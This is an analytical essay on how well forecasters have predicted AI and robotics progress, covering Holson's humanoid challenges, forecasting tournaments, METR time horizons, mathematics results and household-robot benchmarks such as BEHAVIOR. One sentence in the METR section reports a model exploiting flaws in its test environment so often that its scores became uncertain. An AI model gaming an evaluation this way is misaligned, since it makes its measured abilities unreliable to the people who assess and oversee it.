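Holson told Scientific American that he had allowed 18 months for the hardest challenges, and Physical Intelligence needed about three. But his original post gave explicit timing for only two of the 15. He expected someone to claim the first door by December, and it happened about two months earlier. He thought the dress shirt was three to ten years away, much longer than the 18 months he later remembered as his upper limit, and nobody had hung it up by the time he published the second set. The evidence for a large error is therefore mostly his recollection. That is believable, since people seldom exaggerate how wrong they were, but it is weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

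Holson's explanation of his mistake is more useful than the size of the mistake. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter needed force sensors, that handling a key needed a hand with many fingers, and that washing up needed a robot built to get wet. Physical Intelligence used ordinary cameras and pincer grippers instead. A wrist camera shows the gripper's rubber and the object deforming, and the model can infer the force from that. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife bending and pressing into the bread.

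This weakens, but does not refute, the argument that household robots have to wait for humanlike touch. The company did not claim the remaining two gold medals because of its gripper, which it said was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange unaided.

The company also trained a standard vision-language model on the chores without the earlier robot training. That model never completed a chore and got only 9% of the way on average. This suggests that the robots succeeded because of their earlier training on robot data rather than because general AI had improved. If so, the challenges measure progress in robotics better than progress in AI as a whole. However, the company sells this approach and tested only one alternative.

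A success rate of 52% was ample for the contest because Holson asked for only one uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working by itself and taking no more than ten times as long as he had. At that rate, a team needs about two attempts to get its video. A household robot would need to be far more reliable. If each chore succeeded independently 52% of the time, a robot would complete three in a row only 14% of the time, and Moravec's customers wanted robots to work for months without a lapse.

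The contest did not test whether skills transfer to new conditions either. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. A reader of Holson's blog argued that, with enough good demonstrations, a model can overfit to most set tasks, learning the particular test but not the general skill. Hall's coffee test guards against this by using an unfamiliar house, and Holson's rules have no equivalent requirement.

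Even so, the results led Holson to change his forecast for home robot products from at least 15 years away to at least six.

### The second set of challenges

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson responded with 15 harder tasks. Several depend on speed or on working with a person, which none of the tasks in the first set did.

- Eggs: catch a thrown egg, fry one and slide it onto a plate with the yolk intact, separate a yolk using the shell
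- Tools: clean up a large ketchup spill completely, hammer in a nail, wind up and throw a yo-yo
- Bedroom: make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, put a cover on a duvet
- Fingertips: open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback, sort a hand of cards without showing it
- Whole body: carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the rubbish, get into a car and fasten the seat belt

Holson added the ketchup task in response to readers who suspected that robots in the first round were moving a sponge around without cleaning much. He said he was less confident in his guesses than before, and he gave no dates this time, so nobody will be able to calculate an error for this set.

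His post does not name any winners. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) provides a hint about one task. At the games it covered in August, humanoids broke records in sprints and other sports but struggled to hammer nails. The researchers' forecasts showed the same split between running and handling objects.

In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era did three tasks from the first set faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It peeled an orange 35% faster, without the tool that Physical Intelligence had used, used a key 25% faster, and turned a sock inside out 30% faster. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* describes the robot as fully autonomous. Both accounts come from the press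 rather than from Holson, who judges the contest. If he accepts the orange result, robots will have completed that task seven months after he set it. The dress shirt task would still be unclaimed, and so would the strict, one-handed version of the key task, unless Xingdong Era's robot used only one hand.

### Direction of error and selection effects

The forecasts that proved too early were mostly about products that people could buy and use at home, while Holson's was about a single success on video. Those events can be decades apart, as they were for driverless cars, so forecasters may typically expect the first video of a laboratory robot doing a chore too late and a robot that people can rely on too early. One contest is weak evidence that forecasts of laboratory feats tend to be too late, though, and the researchers who expected robots to fold laundry like a shop employee by 2022 predicted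 such a feat too early.

The people who make public forecasts are also an unusual group. Founders need investors, and a founder who doesn't expect home robots until 2045 will struggle to attract them. Brooks started predicting because other people's optimism annoyed him. Holson wanted challenges that were just out of reach, and described his list as partly a prediction of what somebody would soon manage. Any surprise on his list was therefore more likely to be an early success than it would have been in a forecast about robot butlers.

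People also remember failed predictions more than correct ones, which biases the record. Someone who said in 1983 that there would be no robot butlers by 1993 was right, but people rarely quote such forecasts. Writers who want to show that robotics is overhyped collect failed forecasts, so the share of failures in their lists doesn't measure how often forecasters are wrong. Published demonstrations have the opposite bias, toward successes. Physical Intelligence did not choose Holson's tasks, but it chose to publish its results, and a company that had failed at the same chores would probably not have published.

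Lists that forecasters fixed in advance and scored in full are much less open to this problem. Brooks's table is one such list. People have disputed his scoring, but he found no home robot that had arrived earlier than his dates. The Metaculus questions are another, but they combine the robot with so much else that readers can learn little about the robot from them. Holson's first set would have been the best test of household skills if he had written down a date for every task.

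## Forecasts of language and reasoning progress

Since 2016, forecasters who made dated, scorable predictions about language and mathematics have mostly underestimated progress. The clearest evidence comes from two tournaments that began in 2021 and 2022 and fixed their questions in advance. Older forecasts about reasoning tended to predict progress too early, much like the forecasts about robots, and some recent reasoning forecasts did too.

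### Two forecasting tournaments

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Professional forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, which Steinhardt had helped create, consists of competition problems for high-school students, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested vision, one with short videos and one with pictures altered to fool the model.

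The forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH in June 2022 would be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on the videos, but slower on the altered pictures. The forecasters had not expected AI to solve half of the MATH problems until 2025, so their signed error was +3 years. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

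The miss looks so large partly because Google's Minerva model happened to set the MATH record on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had announced it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The error in years would hardly have changed, so it is the better measure here.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, but this can't fully explain the miss. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50% by 2026. Forecasters did better once they had seen the jump. When the best MATH score reached 69.6% in June 2023, it was close to the middle of Steinhardt's forecast from a year earlier, and the crowd on Metaculus did about as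 well.

The second tournament ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the 38 questions that had known answers. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

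| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, and AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this about a one in 43 chance, and the experts about one in 12. These four results are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent mistakes would be, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups were no more accurate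 than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### How METR measures time horizons

Exam scores are poor measures of long-run progress because they stop at 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate too quickly, with the best models soon scoring near the top. METR's time horizon measures how long a task AI can do. It avoids this problem because developers can always write longer tasks.

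METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable timings, METR uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which has this form:

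natural log of the odds of success = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A typical β is 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that value, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only when tasks are about 24 minutes or shorter.

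A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR compares AI with a newly hired person who doesn't know the project, so an experienced employee would often be faster than the task lengths suggest.

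### The trend through 2026

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Another 20 months of growth would have raised this to about 7 hours at the slower rate and about 31 hours at the faster one. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

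Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, roughly a working week. In March, Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. METR's update came out with six weeks of the year left.

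The individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then passed 16 hours, a range in which METR had only five of its 228 tasks, according to The Decoder. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that just 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the frontier advanced in 2025. Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment so often that its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

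*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those timings as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed that range by March 2025, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

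A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from benchmark trends that the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is Naam's own reconstruction, and Naam discusses the possibility that some of the tasks OpenAI's staff assigned were impossible. But the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong, and in October OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

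METR also tested judgement in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best designs improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", so judgement is improving too, but METR doesn't yet have a reliable trend for it.

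### Driving and other domains

METR's 2025 comparison applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks and to self-driving, a rare case of physical and mental tasks being measured on one scale. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

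Progress in driving was much slower. Horizons for Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows eightfold in five years, while one that doubles every four months grows more than 30,000-fold.

METR took the average distance that Tesla drivers reported between disengagements, when a person takes over from the software, and converted it to driving time using assumed speeds. Those drivers may have used the software only where they expected it to work. METR also thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the necessary data. The slow rate of progress may therefore reflect Tesla's software more than self-driving in general.

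Driving is the only physical activity that METR discusses in its conclusions. METR also gathered scores on 18 tasks from RLBench, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, using the length of the demonstrations as the human time. It listed finer-grained data on those tasks among possible future work. Driving involves almost no handling of objects, so even a solid driving trend would be little help in predicting when robots will be able to wash dishes.

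A low starting score can be a poor guide to how soon a skill will catch up, as computer use showed in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, rose that year from 24.5% to 72.6%, about equal to the human score of 72.4%. Computer use had seemed about two years behind other skills, but it caught up quickly because it was improving just as fast. Household robots could do the same if they improve quickly, however bad they are now.

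### Mathematics in late 2026

AI's results in mathematics now go well beyond contests. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before. The day after the models found the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

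By djbinder's count, 32 well-known open problems were resolved in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. In djbinder's wider sample of 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This suggests that AI is not simply searching for counterexamples, which may take more persistence than insight.

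Forecasts made only months ahead were also too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this prediction was probably wrong, although it was harder to check than she had expected.

### Chess, conversation and exams as warnings

Language and reasoning milestones should have to pass the same four tests as physical milestones to count as leading indicators. Chess does badly on them. A forecaster who took Deep Blue's victory in 1997 as a sign that transformative AI was less than five years away would have been wrong every year until at least 2021. In its comparison, METR mentions the suggestion that chess engines have time horizons of years, meaning that a person would need years to match their play. A very long horizon in one narrow domain therefore doesn't signal that transformative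 AI is near. Go followed in 2016 and poker between 2017 and 2019, also without transforming the economy.

The evidence on conversation and exams is less settled. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he would be "super-impressed" by a system that solved 80% of MATH, and OpenAI's o1 solved about 95% in September 2024. No transformation has followed either result so far. But a prediction that one would follow within five years can't be proved wrong before 2029 or 2030, so it is too early to call these results false alarms like chess.

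Today's milestones in mathematics and software come from models that also do many other things, so they are better evidence of general ability than a chess program's success. There is also a plausible reason for them to come before transformative AI. AI needs software and research skills, but not the ability to make coffee, to speed up AI research, which METR believes it has already done at Anthropic.

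They do worse on correlation with the event. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Automatic checking makes a milestone easy to judge, but also makes it easy for companies to train models to reach that milestone. If the gains don't carry over to choosing research directions or running an organisation, time horizons could keep doubling for years before the economy changes much. The gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal work suggests that the gains carry over only in part.

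We also can't use people's records of forecasting benchmarks to decide whose forecasts of general AI to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

### Forecasts that were too early

The economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, so their forecast was 29 years too early. That error is close to the one made by a Wall Street analyst who expected household robots by 1993.

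More recent forecasts have also been too early, though by much less. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted that AI would score 85% on a benchmark of software repairs by the end of that August. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that month that the best score was about 75%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably strong arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Models passed that length about six months later.

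Whether *AI 2027* is still ahead of events depends on the measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam calculated that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Both can be right, because AI can speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks.

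Some forecasts were accurate. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey of 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, how AI would do that year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they underestimated AI's score on OSWorld by about 13 percentage points and on a cybersecurity benchmark by about 20.

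### How the errors compare

The table sets some of these forecasts beside earlier ones about robots and general AI.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Actual | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer becomes world chess champion | 1958 | 1968 | 1997 | −29 |
| AI matches the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | +25 |
| AI solves half of MATH | 2021 | 2025 | 2022 | +3 |
| Metaculus's weaker general AI | 2023 | January 2026 | Not yet | −0.9 or worse |
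| Real market for personal robots that do varied chores | 1983 | 1993 | Not yet | −33 or worse |
| Robot folds laundry like a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not yet | −4 or worse |
| Robot outruns the fastest people over 5 km | 2016 | 2028 | 2026 | +2 |
| Robot does Holson's hardest completed chores | 2025 | Early 2027 | Late 2025 | Up to +1.25 |

Forecasters have underestimated progress in reasoning and overestimated it in robotics, but the contrast is narrower than the largest numbers suggest. The best evidence is still the 2016 survey, whose respondents were too early about laundry and 25 years too late about the Putnam, a contrast that differences between forecasters can't explain. In the 2022 tournament, the people who underestimated AI's exam scores also overestimated physical technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters'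 median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Like robotics, carbon capture depends on building expensive equipment that works outside a laboratory.

Part of the contrast comes from how far ahead people were looking. A forecast of 2050 can be too late by many more years than a forecast of 2022, and the forecasts for 2025 covered only a year. When people made the forecast also matters. The chess forecast of 1958 and the robot forecast of 1983 missed by similar amounts, and both came long before computers had the power that modern AI uses.

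The wording of a forecast may affect its accuracy as much as its subject does. Most of the language forecasts are about test scores, which a laboratory can reach once and publish, so they resemble Holson's video challenges more than Brooks's predictions about products. Language models do much worse at messy work for an employer than their test scores suggest. But wording can't explain why the laundry forecast was too early, because it required only a demonstration.

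In a cleaner comparison, the same forecasters would predict, on the same day, next year's best success rates on a set of household chores in unfamiliar homes and on a set of software tasks of similar difficulty for current systems. Because both forecasts would cover the same length of time and use the same measure, any remaining difference in their errors would be much easier to attribute to the robots.

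## Benchmark scores for household and navigation tasks

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, where simulated robots compete at whole household chores, the best success rate rose from 12% in 2025 to 48% in 2026. Older benchmarks, dating back to 2019, test easier parts of housework, such as finding an object, so together the scores show roughly the order in which machines acquired the skills.

### Finding objects and following instructions

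Habitat, a simulator that Facebook's AI researchers released in 2019, puts a virtual robot inside 3D scans of real buildings. In its simplest task, point-goal navigation, the robot has to reach a set of coordinates in a building it has never seen, using a camera and a sensor that reports its position. In object-goal navigation, it gets only a word, such as "chair", and has to find one. Neither task requires the robot to touch anything. Researchers report the success rate and a stricter score that takes account of the route's length. On the stricter score, a robot that travels 20 metres to a chair 10 metres away gets half marks.

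ALFRED, a benchmark from 2020, gives a program instructions such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. The program moves through simulated rooms and issues commands such as "pick up", "open" or "slice". Once it has selected the right object, the simulator does the grasping. ALFRED therefore tests whether a program can work out what to do and where, but hardly tests its ability to handle objects.

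| Benchmark | What the robot does | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, point goal | Reaches coordinates | Nearly 100% (2019) | – |
| Habitat, object goal | Finds a kind of object | About 25% (2020) | 65% (2023) |
| ALFRED, unfamiliar rooms | Follows instructions; grasping is automatic | 0.4% (2020) | 46% (2022) |
| BEHAVIOR | Does whole chores, including the handling | 12% (2025) | 48% (2026) |

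Navigation scores rose before household-task scores, as Goldberg's account of simulation would predict. The dates are more informative than the percentages, because the tasks differ in length and difficulty and the two object-goal scores come from different sets of scanned homes.

Planning a long chore can be difficult even when the system doesn't have to work out how to grasp objects. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ALFRED's list of actions and assigned routines with about nine goals each. Their best system, which used GPT-5, met 59% of the goals but completed only 16% of the routines. People met 93% of the goals. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do considerably better.

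### Contests with real robots

RoboCup@Home has tested real robots since 2006 in a mock apartment, where referees award teams points for jobs such as greeting guests, carrying luggage and putting away groceries. The competition is still running (Robohub, *Competing in RoboCup@Home and winning the 2026 best paper award*), but its organisers keep revising the tasks and the scoring. A team's points from different years are therefore hard to compare, and forecasters can't get a trend from them.

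The second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August 2026, included a household event lasting about half an hour. Robots had to pick things up from the floor, put a wallet where it belonged, wash and hang up clothes, fold trousers and open doors. When a parcel arrived partway through, the robot had to fetch it and then return to its earlier task. A robot from the Chinese company Galbot beat 15 other teams with nearly full marks and no remote control, according to 张 (2026), in *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用*. The article, which reads like company publicity, also reports that the organisers halved the score of any robot that a person steered remotely, yet most teams in the household, restaurant and shop events chose remote control. If those teams were trying to win, they must have expected their robots to score less than half as much alone as under remote control.

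### How the BEHAVIOR Challenge works

Researchers at Stanford University run the BEHAVIOR Challenge in a simulator called OmniGibson, which models doors, cloth and liquids, as well as processes such as cooking and slicing. The standard robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms with pincer grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. Tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and many require moving between rooms.

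The first BEHAVIOR Challenge had 50 tasks and 10,000 demonstrations, according to the contest's *Past Events*. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks in seven simulated homes, and 20,000 demonstrations lasting 1,950 hours in total. People recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by steering the simulated robot, and teams could train on all of them. The organisers then tested the leading entries on hidden versions of the same tasks, with different starting positions for the objects and the robot.

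They rank entries by q-score, which gives partial credit:

q-score of one attempt = goal conditions met at the end ÷ all goal conditions

Suppose the task is to put four mugs in a cupboard, and each mug is one condition. In four attempts, the robot puts away four, three, one and zero mugs. Its q-scores are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so its average is 0.5. Its success rate is 25%, because it finished the task once. The contest averages the q-scores within each task and then across tasks.

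### Results in 2025 and 2026

Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge with a q-score of 0.26 on the hidden test and completed 12.4% of its attempts (BEHAVIOR Challenge, *Challenge Leaderboard*). *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists the official top six for 2026 and describes the system that came second.

| Rank in 2026 | Team | q-score, hidden test | Success rate |
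|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 5 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 6 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The North Star, a team from Huawei, came fourth in 2025 with a q-score of 0.12. With 20 hidden versions of each task, a system makes 2,000 attempts, so chance moves its success rate by only about one percentage point. The gap between first and second place is too large to be due to chance, but fourth and fifth are practically tied.

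Scores on the public test versions can be much higher than on the hidden ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) presents A2-MEAS, in which a language model watches the robot, diagnoses its failures and sends corrections to a separate movement model. On the public versions, it had a q-score of 0.641 and a success rate of 45.4%. The Anyverse entry, which used this method, scored 0.498 and 32.0% on the hidden test, and these are the figures to compare with other teams. The hidden versions don't seem to be harder in general, since He and colleagues' system scored about the same on both. The entry may have been an earlier version of A2-MEAS, or its developers may have chosen settings that happened to suit the public versions.

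The most informative comparison between the two years comes from the former winners. They kept the basic design of their 2025 system and trained it for longer, on twice as many tasks, with various improvements and bug fixes (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). On the 50 tasks that both contests shared, the system's q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371. It now used one model for all the tasks instead of dividing them among four, and had less time for each task. It scored 0.392 across all 100 tasks. The team's full entry, which used GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks, came ninth.

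Even this comparison is imperfect, because the 2026 figure comes from the team's own run on the public versions. But the team's public and hidden scores were almost identical in 2025, so the difference probably doesn't matter much.

### Why long tasks are hard

A chore succeeds only if every necessary step does. If a chore has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then:

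chance of completing the chore = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 50-step chore 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the chore only 8% of the time. To complete the chore 90% of the time, it can fail only about once in 475 steps.

The same formula helps explain how a success rate can quadruple in a year. If every BEHAVIOR task had 50 steps, going from 12.4% to 48.2% would mean raising the success rate of each step from 95.9% to 98.6%. That cuts errors per step by about two thirds, which is a big improvement but less startling than the change in the overall score. A benchmark score can therefore stay near zero for years while robots steadily improve, and then rise suddenly.

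Real failures are not independent, however. A system with an independent 59% chance of meeting each of nine goals would meet all nine less than 1% of the time, but Zhu and colleagues' system completed 16% of its routines, so its failures must have been concentrated in the harder ones. Robots can also retry failed steps. If a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps notices every failure and retries the step once, its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to nearly 90%.

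Noticing a failure and recovering from it is hard to learn from the contest's data. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* explains that the 2025 demonstrations contained only successes, so a robot that dropped something was in a situation it had never seen. Many moments also look alike. A robot facing a closed fridge may be about to open it or may have just shut it, and a single camera image doesn't show which. Larchenko and colleagues' 2026 model was still trained without examples of recovery, but it picked up a beetroot after dropping it and carried on. They think the wider range of tasks gave it more actions to draw on.

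They also labelled the causes of failure on ten tasks in both years. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 attempts to fewer than seven. Many of the earlier ones occurred because the 2025 model had trained on the ends of recordings, where operators kept moving after finishing the job. Failures from poor dexterity stayed at about 30 attempts, partly because more attempts in the later year got as far as the difficult handling.

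Results by task from He and colleagues show the same weakness. In 30 attempts at each task, their robot moved boxes to storage 28 times and made microwave popcorn 29 times, but attached a camera to a tripod only twice and set up a coffee station only once. All the attempts used one robot in one simulator, so they are better evidence that handling lags behind navigation than a comparison between Habitat and BEHAVIOR would be.

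### Known tasks and changed rules

Hall's coffee test takes place in a stranger's house, but BEHAVIOR's hidden test uses chores and homes that the teams have already seen, with the objects moved. Larchenko and colleagues' model receives a learned code for each of the 100 tasks instead of reading an instruction, so nobody could ask it to do another task without more training. They also trained 17 add-on modules for different groups of tasks and chose in advance which module would handle each task. The rules allow all of this, but the 48% success rate is for familiar chores.

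A small change can be enough to make such a system fail. On the bacon-cooking task, Larchenko and colleagues' 2025 system had a q-score of 0.757, and their 2026 model had zero. In seven of the ten test versions, the bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below where it had been in every demonstration. The 2026 model also failed the other three, so the shelf can't be the whole explanation.

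In 2025, a separate track of the contest gave robots privileged information, such as the exact positions of objects, which a real robot would have to work out for itself. The best entry with access to this information still came only fifth, with a q-score below 0.1. For 2026, BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* limits robots to cameras, depth sensing and their sense of their own joints during the test, though teams can still use privileged information in training.

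Robots in 2026 had 1.5 times the length of the average demonstration to complete a task, down from twice the length in 2025, which makes the rise in scores more impressive. However, He and colleagues' system scored 0.639 on the 50 new tasks and 0.588 on the 50 old ones, so its average across all 100 slightly overstates the improvement since 2025.

Those limits count simulated time, and the simulation pauses while the robot's software computes, whereas a pan on a real stove would keep heating. The rules that the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) announced in October allowed about 10.85 hours for the longest task, which involved roughly 22 minutes of simulated activity.

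Partial-credit scores also need careful interpretation. The robot tested by He et al. had an average score of 0.45 at picking up toys but never finished the job in 30 attempts. The score helps researchers distinguish a system that nearly works from one that does nothing, but the success rate, which was zero here, matters more to someone who wants the toys picked up.

Choosing the best attempts makes a larger difference than any of these. He and colleagues calculated that keeping the best result for each test version across all their past runs would have raised their success rate from about 41% to 79.5%. The organisers forbid this, but a company can do it when choosing which video to publish. The gap also suggests that the systems can already do most of these chores and mainly lack consistency.

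There is some evidence that the methods work outside simulation. On a real robot, A2-MEAS's movement model succeeded 57.9% of the time across 12 tabletop tasks, compared with 26.7% for π0.5, a widely used VLA. In a pour-over coffee test, plain retries worked 14% of the time after a failure at one of the filter steps, but with an extra module trained for recovery the robot completed the step 94% of the time. These tasks are far shorter than most of BEHAVIOR's, so we can't infer from them what the winning system would score in a real house.

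### The 88% failure figure

The often-quoted statistic that robots fail at 88% of household tasks comes from Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI. It almost certainly refers to the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner, which had a success rate of 12.4% and therefore a failure rate of 87.6%.

If so, the figure is for one simulated robot doing 50 long chores, with no credit for a chore that it almost finished. It was also the best result of 18 entries, ten of which completed fewer than 2% of their attempts on the public versions. As a description of robots in general, the figure is too high because it is the best result, but also too low because many useful household jobs are much shorter than BEHAVIOR's.

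The 88% figure is also out of date, as it describes the state of the art in November 2025. The equivalent figure for the 2026 winner is 52%. On the original 50 tasks, He and colleagues' system failed 62% of its attempts at the public versions.

### Whether any score moved ahead of general AI

Virtual robots had almost mastered point-goal navigation in 2019, before language models could write useful software. But the system that did so had trained on that one task for 2.5 billion steps and could do nothing else, so its success was about as weak a sign of general AI as Deep Blue's success at chess. Scores on ALFRED rose later, partly with the help of language models. The 2022 system in the table used one to decide where to look for objects.

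BEHAVIOR is much harder for a single-skill machine, and its scores came after the advances in reasoning. In November 2025, when the best robot completed 12% of the benchmark's chores, AI had already reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad. The big improvement came a year later, when the winning team used general AI to help. According to 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), Huawei's team had coding agents write programs for the robot, run them, study the logs and videos, and fix errors, with some human correction. The agents' own models never changed. The robot improved because the agents were good at software, which is a language and reasoning skill.

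The runners-up did not use such agents. They built their system on Cosmos 3, a large NVIDIA model already trained on text, images and video, and their results improved substantially when they switched to this kind of model from a VLA. Larchenko and colleagues improved by 0.11 without changing their basic model. This suggests that more training on robot data and better engineering also help, but that these alone would have left them far behind the leaders.

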